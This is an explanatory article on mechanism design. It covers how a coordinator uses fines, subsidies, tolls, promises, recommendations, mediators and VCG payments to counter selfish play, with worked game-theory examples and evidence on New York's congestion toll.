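# How a central coordinator can use incentives to prevent selfish play in multi-agent systems

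## Why does selfish play leave everyone worse off, and what can a coordinator change?

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules under which people who pursue their own interests still reach a good result together. While game theory predicts how participants will behave under given rules, mechanism design starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it. The coordinator is the party that sets the rules, such as a government that taxes pollution, an auction house, an employer who writes contracts, or a program that shares out computing time. Economists also call the coordinator the designer, the principal, the planner or the centre.

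### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual illustration of selfish play going wrong is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which amounts to cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which amounts to defecting. A lone confessor goes free while the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent they get token sentences. In points, where more is better and Row's payoff comes first:

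| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives Row more points in both cases, so Row doesn't need to predict what Column will do. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help much, since a player still gains 2 points by breaking the promise if the other keeps it. The players need not be selfish in the everyday sense. The payoffs can stand for any goals, so two charities with different causes could face the same problem.

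Larger groups face a similar problem, which Garrett Hardin popularised as the tragedy of the commons. Farmers share a pasture that stays usable only if enough of them keep their cows off it. Suppose each farmer gains 4 points from a usable pasture and loses 1 point by keeping a cow at home. A farmer who holds back gets 3 if enough others do the same and −1 if they don't. A farmer who grazes gets 4 or 0. Grazing is therefore 1 point better either way, except in the rare case where one farmer's cow determines whether the pasture stays usable. If all the farmers reason this way, they all graze and each gets 0.

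A player is any person, firm or piece of software whose choice affects the result. A strategy is a player's plan of action for every situation the player may face. A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the others do, as defection is here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) uses uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for player i's payoff when i plays sᵢ and the others play s₋ᵢ. In this notation, a set of strategies s* is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ′.

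Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but some other games have several. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, though neither is a dominant strategy.

When players do not know each other's payoffs, the corresponding concept is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy gives it the best average payoff, given correct beliefs about how likely the others' payoffs are and given that the others play their equilibrium strategies. For example, suppose two bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows only its own value, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. A bidder with value 0.8 therefore bids 0.4, wins 80% of the time and gains 0.4 when it wins, for an average of 0.32. Bidding 0.3 would win 60%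 of the time and bidding 0.5 would always win, but either would average only 0.30.

### What a coordinator can set and what it may not know

The coordinator's most familiar tool is money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 3 for each defection lowers Row's payoffs for defecting from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2. Cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, so nobody pays the fine. Road tolls work on the same principle.

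A coordinator can also choose the rule that turns players' choices into an outcome, without using money. Chremos and Malikopoulos borrow an example from the economist Eric Maskin, in which a parent wants to split a cake between two children so that both are content. The parent doesn't know how each child values different parts of the cake, so an even cut may seem unfair to one of them. The parent therefore has one child cut and the other choose. The cutter gets the piece the other child leaves, and so has a strong incentive to make the pieces equal.

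A coordinator can also use recommendations and information. A traffic light gives drivers no money and takes no choice away from them, but once others obey it, it makes sense to obey it too. Chremos and Malikopoulos describe a newer line of work, information design, in which the planner decides what the players learn without changing resources or payments.

When the players are programs, their designer can sometimes change their goals directly. For example, a firm that owns a fleet of delivery robots can include in each robot's reward a penalty for the delay it causes the others. If the designer can dictate every strategy, there is no incentive problem. According to Dash, Jennings and Parkes (2003), in *Computational-Mechanism Design*, this is rarely possible because the programs usually represent different owners with conflicting aims. In that case, the designer can impose only the rules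 of interaction.

These powers are limited because the coordinator may not know what the players want or what their costs are, and may not see what they do. In a lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018), Roger Myerson calls it a basic fact that people "will not share private information or exert hidden efforts without appropriate incentives". The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives everyday examples: insurance sellers overstate their costs to raise the price, people who would benefit from a joint project understate the benefit to reduce their contribution, and well-insured workers call in sick when they are not.

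The fine of 3 works only if the coordinator can see who defected and knows that defecting gains a player 2 points, not 20. A coordinator that knew everything could compute and enforce the best possible outcome, called the first-best. Otherwise it must look for the second-best, which is the best outcome possible given the players' incentives, their freedom not to take part, and the available money.

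### The basic terms, in one auction

Three research groups want the same night on a telescope. The night is worth 10 to group A, 7 to group B and 4 to group C, and each group knows only its own value. This private information is called the group's type. In other settings, a type might be the time a computer needs for a task or a network operator's cost of carrying a message.

Most of the theory assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that a player's utility is the value it places on the outcome minus the money it pays. If A values a night on the telescope at 10 and pays 6 for it, its utility is 10 − 6 = 4. This assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to every player at every level of payment, which is reasonable for small sums but less so for a bidder who would have to borrow. Social welfare is the sum of the players' values before payments, so it is 10 if A gets the night and 4 if C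 does.

A mechanism is a rule that turns the players' messages or actions into an outcome and, where the setting allows, payments. One example is "the highest bidder gets the night and pays its bid." A lottery is also a mechanism. It needs no messages or money, but it yields an average welfare of only 7.

The coordinator would like honest messages, and theorists distinguish three strengths of honesty.

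A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if telling the truth is best for each player whatever the others do. Suppose the highest bidder gets the night but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, A wins and pays 7. A's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding lower gains nothing, and with a bid of 6 A would lose the night and miss a gain of 3. If C exaggerated by bidding 11, it would win but pay 10 for a night worth 4 to it.

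Ex-post truthfulness is a little weaker. Telling the truth is best for each player, whatever the others' types, as long as the others follow their prescribed strategies. Dash and colleagues illustrate this with a rising-price auction, where being truthful means bidding until the price passes your value. That is the best A can do if B and C bid the same way. But if B plans to bid up to a million as soon as the price touches 5, A would do better to jump straight from 4 to 8, winning the night without triggering B's plan.

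A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, or BIC, if telling the truth is best on average over the others' types, provided that they tell the truth too. In the example of two bidders with values between 0 and 1, the coordinator can ask for their values, give the item to the higher bidder and charge the winner half of what it reported. The coordinator now does the halving that the bidders did for themselves, so truthful reporting is best on average. By the revelation principle, a coordinator can always rebuild an equilibrium as a truthful mechanism in this way. Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, though, because a bidder with value 0.8 who learned that its rival had reported 0.2 would report 0.21. The rule also depends on the coordinator knowing how the values are distributed, since half is the right fraction only for two bidders with evenly spread values.

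Players in a dominant-strategy incentive-compatible (DSIC) mechanism don't need beliefs about each other's values or rationality. This makes DSIC mechanisms the least demanding for players, but also the hardest to build.

Two more conditions are individual rationality and budget balance. Individual rationality means that no player is worse off for joining. The second-price rule meets this condition, since A gains 3 and the losers pay nothing. A flat entry fee of 1 would leave B and C worse off, so they might not take part. Weak budget balance means that the coordinator never has to add money, and the telescope auction meets it because it takes in 7. Strong budget balance means that the payments among the players sum to zero. The coordinator could try to achieve this by splitting A's 7 equally between B and C, but then B would want to bid 9 to raise its own refund, so bidding would no longer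 be honest. Paying each player in the prisoner's dilemma a bonus of 3 for cooperating works, but it fails both forms of budget balance because it costs the coordinator 6 every time.

### Where the field came from

Mechanism design has roots in the debate over whether a planned economy could do as well as a market. Leonid Hurwicz made the question mathematical. Economists usually treated the economic system as given, but Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, treat its structure as the unknown to solve for. Hurwicz's 1960 definition treats a mechanism as a set of rules for exchanging messages. People write to one another or to a centre, and the rules fix in advance which outcome follows from whatever they write. Early work compared such systems by how much communication and calculation they needed and set incentives aside, according to the Royal Swedish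 Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). Hurwicz added incentives in 1972 with the concept of incentive compatibility.

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner of a sealed-bid auction pay the second-highest bid. Economists were slow to see that the idea applied beyond auctions. Until about 1970, most agreed with Paul Samuelson that no scheme could fund public goods such as clean air efficiently, because people would hide what the goods were worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then showed, in 1971 and 1973, that a scheme could get players with quasilinear preferences to reveal their true values and could choose the efficient level of a public good, although its payments would not in general match the cost. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 economics prize "for having laid the foundations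 of mechanism design theory" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The design of economic institutions*, 2007).

Computer scientists who designed network protocols had assumed that every computer would follow instructions unless it was faulty or malicious. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, first presented in 1999, pointed out that machines on the internet belong to different owners and will probably do what suits those owners. A router may not forward other people's traffic, and a server may not lend its idle capacity, so an algorithm needs payments as well as instructions. Researchers in distributed AI had already applied mechanism design to software agents in the 1990s, and Nisan and Ronen took the word "agent" from them.

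### What the classical theory assumes

Dash and colleagues call the theory "beautiful but brittle", because it models players in a particular way and then optimises for that model.

The analysis of selfish play assumes that players are rational, so each works out its best strategy and plays it. Real players may lack the computing power to do this, or may not bother. One explanation for why people shared files on KaZaA, when they could have downloaded without sharing, is that they left the program on its default settings.

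It assumes that players act alone. In the telescope auction, B could agree with A to stay out, so that A would pay 4 instead of 7, and the two could split the 3 saved.

The auction also relies on the coordinator being honest. A dishonest coordinator could open the sealed bids, announce that the second-highest was 9 instead of 7, and keep the extra 2 without A being able to tell.

Finally, it assumes that the coordinator can compute anything. One telescope night is easy to allocate. But if the coordinator sells 30 nights at once, and groups care about combinations of nights, each group may have a value for more than a billion different bundles. Even if the coordinator knows all those values, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

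## How can a coordinator change behaviour that it can see?

A coordinator's task is simplest when it sees every action and knows every payoff. It can then subsidise good choices, fine bad ones, make promises or give recommendations. These tools differ in cost and in how much power the coordinator needs to use them.

### Subsidies and fines

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains at most 2 points by defecting, so a subsidy of 2 for cooperating cancels that gain. Against a cooperator, cooperating and defecting now both bring 5, and against a defector, cooperating brings 2 and defecting 1. Any subsidy above 2 breaks the tie in favour of cooperating. When both players cooperate, the coordinator pays 4 per round, or 400 over 100 rounds.

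A fine of slightly more than 2 for defecting changes the players' incentives as much as a subsidy of the same size for cooperating. Like the earlier fine of 3, it costs nobody anything if the players believe it will be enforced. A subsidy of 2 that the coordinator funds with a flat charge of 2 per player gives exactly the same payoffs as a fine of 2. A government can fine people, but a charity or a trade association usually can't, so it has to pay for cooperation instead.

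A fine also has to be large enough to allow for missed offences. If the coordinator catches one defection in four, the average penalty is a quarter of the fine, so the fine must exceed 8 to outweigh a gain of 2 from defecting.

### Promises that the coordinator never has to keep

A coordinator that can't fine players may still be able to change their behaviour without paying them. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider that can't change the rules, forbid actions or take money from the players. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, so it must see their actions and they must trust it to pay.

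In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will choose hare, since it brings a certain 3. If a coordinator promises 4 to any hunter who hunts stag alone, stag brings 4 whatever the other does, so it becomes a dominant strategy. Both then hunt stag, and the coordinator never has to pay.

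Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a k-implementation if it leads rational players to a desired outcome and costs the coordinator at most k when they get there. They assume only that no player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. For a single desired outcome z in a finite game, they prove that the lowest cost is

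k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is its part in the outcome and xᵢ is any strategy it could switch to. In words, the coordinator must pay each player what that player would gain by deviating while everyone else complies. It can promise as much as it likes for cases where others don't comply, because those cases don't arise. It follows that an outcome costs nothing to bring about exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt the cost is 0. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 2 + 2 = 4, so no clever promise can get both players to cooperate for less than the plain subsidy.

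In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets half as much, 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The coordinator promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now the dominant choice for agent 1 and slow is the dominant choice for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the coordinator pays nothing.

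These promises are larger than they need to be, which is risky if the agents can make a deal. If both choose fast, they collect a total of 3 + 3 + 10 = 16, more than the 10 they get by splitting up. Promises of 2 and 5 would make the same choices dominant, but the agents would then get only 8 in total if both chose fast and 9 if both chose slow.

The method is weaker when players have private information about their payoffs. The coordinator can't tell the possible cases apart, so it has to make the same promises in all of them. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's games, the promise for one action must be at least 7 higher than the promise for another action in one case, and at least 1 lower in a different case. No promises can meet both conditions, whatever the budget. Another limit is that working out whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard if the coordinator would accept any of several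 outcomes.

### Pigou's two roads

Payments are more useful when the good outcome is not an equilibrium. The standard example is a traffic problem that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. There are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic.

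The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and everyone spends an hour. If a fraction x took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

The average travel time is lowest where its slope, 2x − 1, is zero, which is at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then spend half an hour and half spend an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. Nobody is worse off than before, but the arrangement would not last, because each driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

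The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the least possible cost. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3, so selfish driving costs a third more than necessary. According to *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this kind of worst-case measure in 1999, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the maximum for any network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic. The maximum is higher when delays rise more steeply. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives a formula for delays that grow as a power of traffic, which comes to about 2.15 for the fourth power. For any family of delay curves, the worst case is a two-road network like Pigou's.

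Charging drivers a toll worth half an hour of their time to use the narrow road solves the problem. Time and toll together are then equivalent to x + 1/2 hours on the narrow road, compared with 1 hour on the wide road, so drivers switch roads until x = 1/2.

The toll does not by itself make drivers better off, though. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half. The whole gain is the revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per driver. Everyone gains if the coordinator shares this equally or spends it on something drivers value as much.

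### The general toll

Let fₑ be the traffic on road e and ℓₑ(fₑ) the time the road takes. The total time that all drivers spend is Σₑ fₑ ℓₑ(fₑ). Adding a little more traffic to road e raises this total at the rate

ℓₑ(fₑ) + fₑ ℓₑ′(fₑ),

where ℓₑ′ is the slope of the delay curve. The first term is the new driver's own time, which the driver already takes into account. The second is the extra delay for everyone else on the road, which a selfish driver ignores. The marginal-cost toll charges for that second term:

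τₑ = fₑ ℓₑ′(fₑ),

with fₑ set at its value in the best traffic pattern. On Pigou's narrow road the slope is 1 and the best traffic is 1/2, so the toll is 1/2. On the wide road the slope is 0, and so is the toll. For a more realistic case, suppose that a road carries 1,000 cars and one more car slows each of them by 0.6 seconds. The toll should then equal the value of 600 seconds, or ten minutes.

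When total travel time is as low as possible, an extra driver would add the same amount to it on every route in use, since otherwise moving someone to a different route would reduce it. With the toll in place, each driver's travel time plus toll equals this added time, so no driver wants to move. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) traces the idea to 1920 and credits Beckmann and colleagues with the proof several decades later.

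Sometimes removing an option works better than pricing it. In Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and one that always takes an hour. Traffic splits evenly and each trip takes 1.5 hours. Adding an instant shortcut between the routes lets drivers use both x-hour roads and skip both fixed ones. Everyone does so, and each trip takes 2 hours. A toll worth half an hour on each x-hour road restores the even split, but each driver then pays a toll on top of the 1.5-hour trip. Closing the shortcut restores the 1.5-hour trip without a toll.

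### When players are large, or value time differently

The 4/3 limit assumes that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in 2005 that the limit for straight-line delays is 5/2 when each player is a whole unit of traffic, such as a firm that sends a large data stream.

A network of three computers, U, V and W, reaches this limit. On the links U→V, U→W, V→W and W→V, the delay in seconds equals the number of firms using the link. The links from V and W back to U have no delay. One firm sends data from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If they all use their direct links, each takes 1 second, for a total of 4. But it is also an equilibrium for every firm to go through the third computer. The two firms that start at U then take 3 seconds each and the other two take 2 seconds each, for a total of 10. No firm saves time by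 switching alone to its direct link, because other firms' detours already use that link.

The total travel time in equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the best possible total. To prove this, let x be the number of players on a road in equilibrium and y the number in the best pattern, and let the travel time on that road be ax + b. No player gains by switching to its route in the best pattern, where each road would then carry at most x + 1 players. Adding this up over all players, the equilibrium total is at most the sum over roads of y(a(x + 1) + b). For whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The equilibrium total is therefore at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of the equilibrium total, which rearranges to the 5/2 bound.

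This is a worst case, but *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) cites an argument that with many players, even large ones, the game behaves nearly as if each were negligible, so 4/3 is the right figure. Tolls are less reliable with a few large players. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) considers delays that grow with the square of traffic and a coordinator who sets each road's toll in advance from that road's delay curve alone. It finds that even with the best such tolls, total delay in the worst case is 16/3 times the minimum.

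The marginal-cost toll also assumes that all drivers value time equally. Suppose half of the drivers on Pigou's roads would pay $20 to save half an hour and half would pay only $5. Any toll between $5 and $20 puts the first group on the narrow road and the second on the wide one, which is the best split. Cole and colleagues prove that charging every driver the same toll on a given road is enough to minimise total time for any mix of drivers who share a starting point and destination, provided they all care at least a little about money. They also show how to compute the tolls when there are finitely many types of driver and the delay curves bend upwards, but warn that the tolls may have to be very large, even when all drivers are alike. Because total time counts an hour equally for everyone, the drivers least willing to pay end up on the slow road.

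### What the New York toll did

On 5 January 2025, New York City began charging vehicles that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Most cars pay $9 a day at peak hours and 75% less overnight. Trucks and buses pay $14.40 to $21.60, and taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip. These charges are much cruder than the theoretical toll, which would vary with the delay on each road.

The best evidence on speeds comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), which uses anonymised data from Google Maps. Because traffic also sped up in most other cities in early 2025, the paper uses traffic in other large US cities to estimate how fast New York's would have moved without the toll, a method known as synthetic control. It finds that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. The first version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*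 (2025), estimated 15% from only two months of data after the launch. The toll barely changed how many people visited the zone, how much they spent there or how clean the air was.

Traffic sped up outside the zone too, most of all on the roads that lead into it. Slides for a draft of the study, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, set out who gains on an average day:

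| | Trips that pay the toll | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Private car trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Average toll | $7.90 | none |
| Net gain to drivers | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

The drivers who pay save less than three minutes a trip, which is worth the toll only if they value their time at $169 an hour or more. The others save about 12 seconds each, but there are a hundred times as many of them. The dollar figures assume that an hour is worth $40 and leave out the benefits of spending the toll revenue. At $21 an hour, drivers as a whole would break even. In a revised abstract, Cook and colleagues put the gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more. As on Pigou's roads, whether the people who pay are better off depends on what the city does with the money.

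*Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people stopped travelling or travelled differently. It uses a general forecasting model, not trained on a comparison city, to predict travel without the toll from earlier patterns, and compares the forecast with what happened. Subway and bus use were each about 6% above the forecast. Total travel fell by nearly 10% inside the zone and rose slightly outside it. The paper concludes that switching to public transport mattered more than giving up trips. Its method can't separate the toll's effect from anything else that changed in 2025, such as more people returning to offices, so it is weaker evidence than the speed estimates.

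In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) studied emergency services near the boundary of the pricing zone. They found faster responses and little sign that the problem had moved to neighbouring areas. At around the same time, the fire department had ordered ambulances to use the nearest hospital, which would distort a simpler comparison.

A coordinator also needs the legal power to charge a toll. In July 2026 an appeals court refused two suburban counties' request to pause New York's congestion toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The toll had raised $500 million in the previous year. In November a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's attempt to end the programme, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026).

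### Recommendations

A coordinator that cannot pay or charge players may still be able to help by telling them what to do. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going.

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other dares, and each driver prefers the one in which they dare. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. If Column swerves with probability q, Row gets 6q + 2(1 − q) on average from swerving and 7q from daring. These are equal when q = 2/3. Each driver then gets 14/3 (about 4.67) on average, and they crash one time in nine.

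Now the coordinator draws one of three cards at random: both swerve, only Row dares, or only Column dares. It privately tells each driver only what that driver should do. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "swerve", so daring brings 7 and swerving brings 6. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so swerving brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring brings (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore do best by obeying. They never crash, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

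The economist Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Formally, it is a probability p(a) for each combination of actions a, such that for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case, in which a player's recommendation carries no news about the others.

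The coordinator can do better still by changing the odds. If it tells both drivers to swerve half the time and tells each driver to dare alone a quarter of the time, each gets 5.25 on average. A driver told to swerve then does equally well by swerving or daring. If the coordinator told both to swerve any more often, drivers would start to dare when told to swerve, because the other driver would be more likely to be swerving too.

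The recommendations must be private, because a driver who learned that both had been told to swerve would dare instead. Recommendations can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, since no player would follow advice to cooperate. Where they do work, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the coordinator can strengthen them at no cost by promising payments that make obedience a dominant strategy but that it doesn't have to make if everyone obeys.

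### Mediators

A mediator has more power than an adviser. Players may hand their move over to it, and it plays for those who do, taking into account who else has delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
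|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Row defects | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Row delegates | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse for Row than defecting, and it is better if Column delegates too. When both delegate, each gets 3 without the coordinator paying or fining anyone. Both players defecting on their own is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because either could switch to delegating without losing anything.

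In Chicken, the mediator can swerve for both drivers if both delegate, and dare for a driver who delegates alone. A driver who refuses then gets at most 2, so both delegating is an equilibrium that gives each of them 6, more than any recommendation could. However, a driver who delegates will crash if the other refuses and dares. The mediator also needs to know who has delegated, and drivers must be unable to take back their move after delegating.

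### Writing the rewards directly

When the agents are programs that one designer builds, the designer can choose what each of them tries to maximise. The obvious choice is to reward every agent with the team's total result, G, so that no agent gains by harming the team. In a large team, however, an agent can hardly tell how its own action affected G, because everyone else's actions affect G too.

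A difference reward removes most of this noise. Agent i gets

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ),

which is the team's result minus what the result would have been without agent i. The agent can't influence the second term, so an action raises Dᵢ exactly when it raises G.

Suppose ten delivery robots each choose between a narrow corridor, which takes as many minutes as there are robots in it, and a wide one, which always takes 10 minutes. The designer wants the lowest total time. If each robot minimises its own time, all ten may use the narrow corridor, for a total of 100 minutes. Under difference rewards, a robot that is one of k in the narrow corridor loses k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 points, k for its own time and k − 1 for the minute it adds to each of the others. A robot in the wide corridor loses 10. The narrow corridor is the better choice for the fifth robot, which loses 9, but not for the sixth, which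 would lose 11. So five robots use each corridor, and the total is 25 + 50 = 75 minutes, the lowest possible. The reward has the same effect as a marginal-cost toll, without using money.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs these subtractions, which reinforcement learning researchers call counterfactual baselines, with the VCG payments that economists use to get honest reports. The designer must be able to work out what would have happened without each agent, which is easy for corridors and much harder for, say, a team writing a report together.

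Difference rewards also don't add up to the team's result. The robots above lose 95 points in total, although they spend only 75 minutes. The Shapley value divides credit in a way that does add up, by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. But among k identical robots in the narrow corridor, each one's share of the k² minutes is k, its own travel time, so the Shapley value recreates the selfish incentives that the designer wanted to remove. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposes that, in teams of planner and worker agents, each agent's reward should combine a score for the whole team's accuracy, a credit based on Shapley values and a score for how well the agent used its tools.

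A team can get stuck at a worse outcome even when its members' rewards are perfectly aligned. Suppose two robots play the stag hunt and each is rewarded for the total, which is 8 if both hunt stag and 6 if both hunt hare. If both are hunting hare, a robot that switches to stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3, so both will keep hunting hare. The designer can fix this with the same insurance that worked for the hunters, a bonus of more than 3 for hunting stag alone. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other robot does, so both hunt stag and neither collects the bonus.

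## How can payments make truthful reporting each player's best choice?

The subsidies, fines and tolls above require the coordinator to know what each choice is worth to each player. When values are private, the coordinator has to ask, and the players' answers depend on how it will use them. If it gives the telescope night for free to the group that reports the highest value, every group gains by reporting a million, so the reports are useless. If the winner instead pays whatever it reported, group A, whose value is 10, gains nothing by reporting 10, so it reports less. If A guesses that 6 is enough and B reports 6.50, B gets the night and welfare is 7 instead of 10.

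### From the second-price auction to the Groves family

The second-price auction solves both problems. Let v be a bidder's value and b the highest bid from anyone else. If b is below v, the bidder wants to win, because it would pay b and gain v − b, and any bid above b wins. If b is above v, the bidder wants to lose, and any bid below b loses. Bidding v gives the bidder the result it wants in both cases, so it doesn't need to know b.

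The price b is also the loss that the winner causes the others. If the winner had stayed away, the runner-up would have had an item worth b to it. Groves payments extend this idea to any choice among a set of options, such as who gets which item or whether to build a bridge. Each player i reports a value v̂ᵢ(k) for every option k. The coordinator picks the option k* with the highest total reported value and charges player i

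tᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(k*),

where hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the other players' reports. *Classic Mechanism Design*, a textbook-style account, proves in a few lines that truth is a dominant strategy. If player i's true value for option k is vᵢ(k), its utility is

vᵢ(k*) − tᵢ = [vᵢ(k*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(k*)] − hᵢ.

Player i can't influence hᵢ, so it wants the coordinator to pick the option that makes the bracket as large as possible. If i reports truthfully, the bracket is the total that the coordinator maximises, so lying can't make it larger, whatever the others report. When everyone is honest, the bracket is social welfare, so each player's payoff is social welfare minus a term it can't influence.

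The simplest choice is hᵢ = 0, but the coordinator would then pay every player the total value that all the others receive. Clarke's version sets hᵢ to the highest total that the others could reach without player i. Player i then pays the difference between that total and what the others actually get. Its utility is what it adds to welfare, which is the total with i minus the best total without i. This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Nobody loses by joining if no player's presence rules out options for the others and no player dislikes what the others would choose in that player's absence.

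*Incentive-based Decentralization* explains that in a yes-or-no decision, a person who changes the result pays the net value that everyone else puts on the opposite result. Suppose three households must decide whether to open a path between their gardens. Opening it is worth 9 to the first household, −4 to the second and −3 to the third. The total is 2, so the path opens. Without the first household the total would be −7, so that household pays 7. The other two did not change the result, so they pay nothing.

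As in the telescope auction, the coordinator can't return the 7 to the other players without giving them a reason to lie. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) therefore look for Groves payments that take as little as possible from the players without making the coordinator add money.

### Two items and three players

A coordinator has two items. Player 1 wants only the pair, which is worth 10 to it. Player 2 wants the first item, worth 8, and player 3 wants the second, worth 7. Giving the pair to player 1 yields welfare of 10, and splitting it between players 2 and 3 yields 15, so the coordinator splits it. The payments are:

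| | Others' best total without the player | Others' total with the player | Payment | Player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Player 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

Without player 2, the coordinator would give the pair to player 1 for a total of 10, since player 3 alone brings only 7. With player 2 present, the others get a total of 7, so player 2 pays 10 − 7 = 3. By the same reasoning, player 3 pays 10 − 8 = 2.

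No player can do better by lying. If player 2 reports 4, it still wins and pays 3. If it reports 2, the split's total reported value falls to 9, so player 1 wins the pair and player 2 loses its gain of 5. Player 1 could win by reporting 16, but it would pay 15 for a pair it values at 10.

If winners paid their own bids, players 2 and 3 would need their combined bids to exceed player 1's, and each would want the other to bid more. If player 1 bid 9.50 and players 2 and 3 bid 5 and 4, player 1 would win and welfare would fall from 15 to 10.

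### Tasks instead of items

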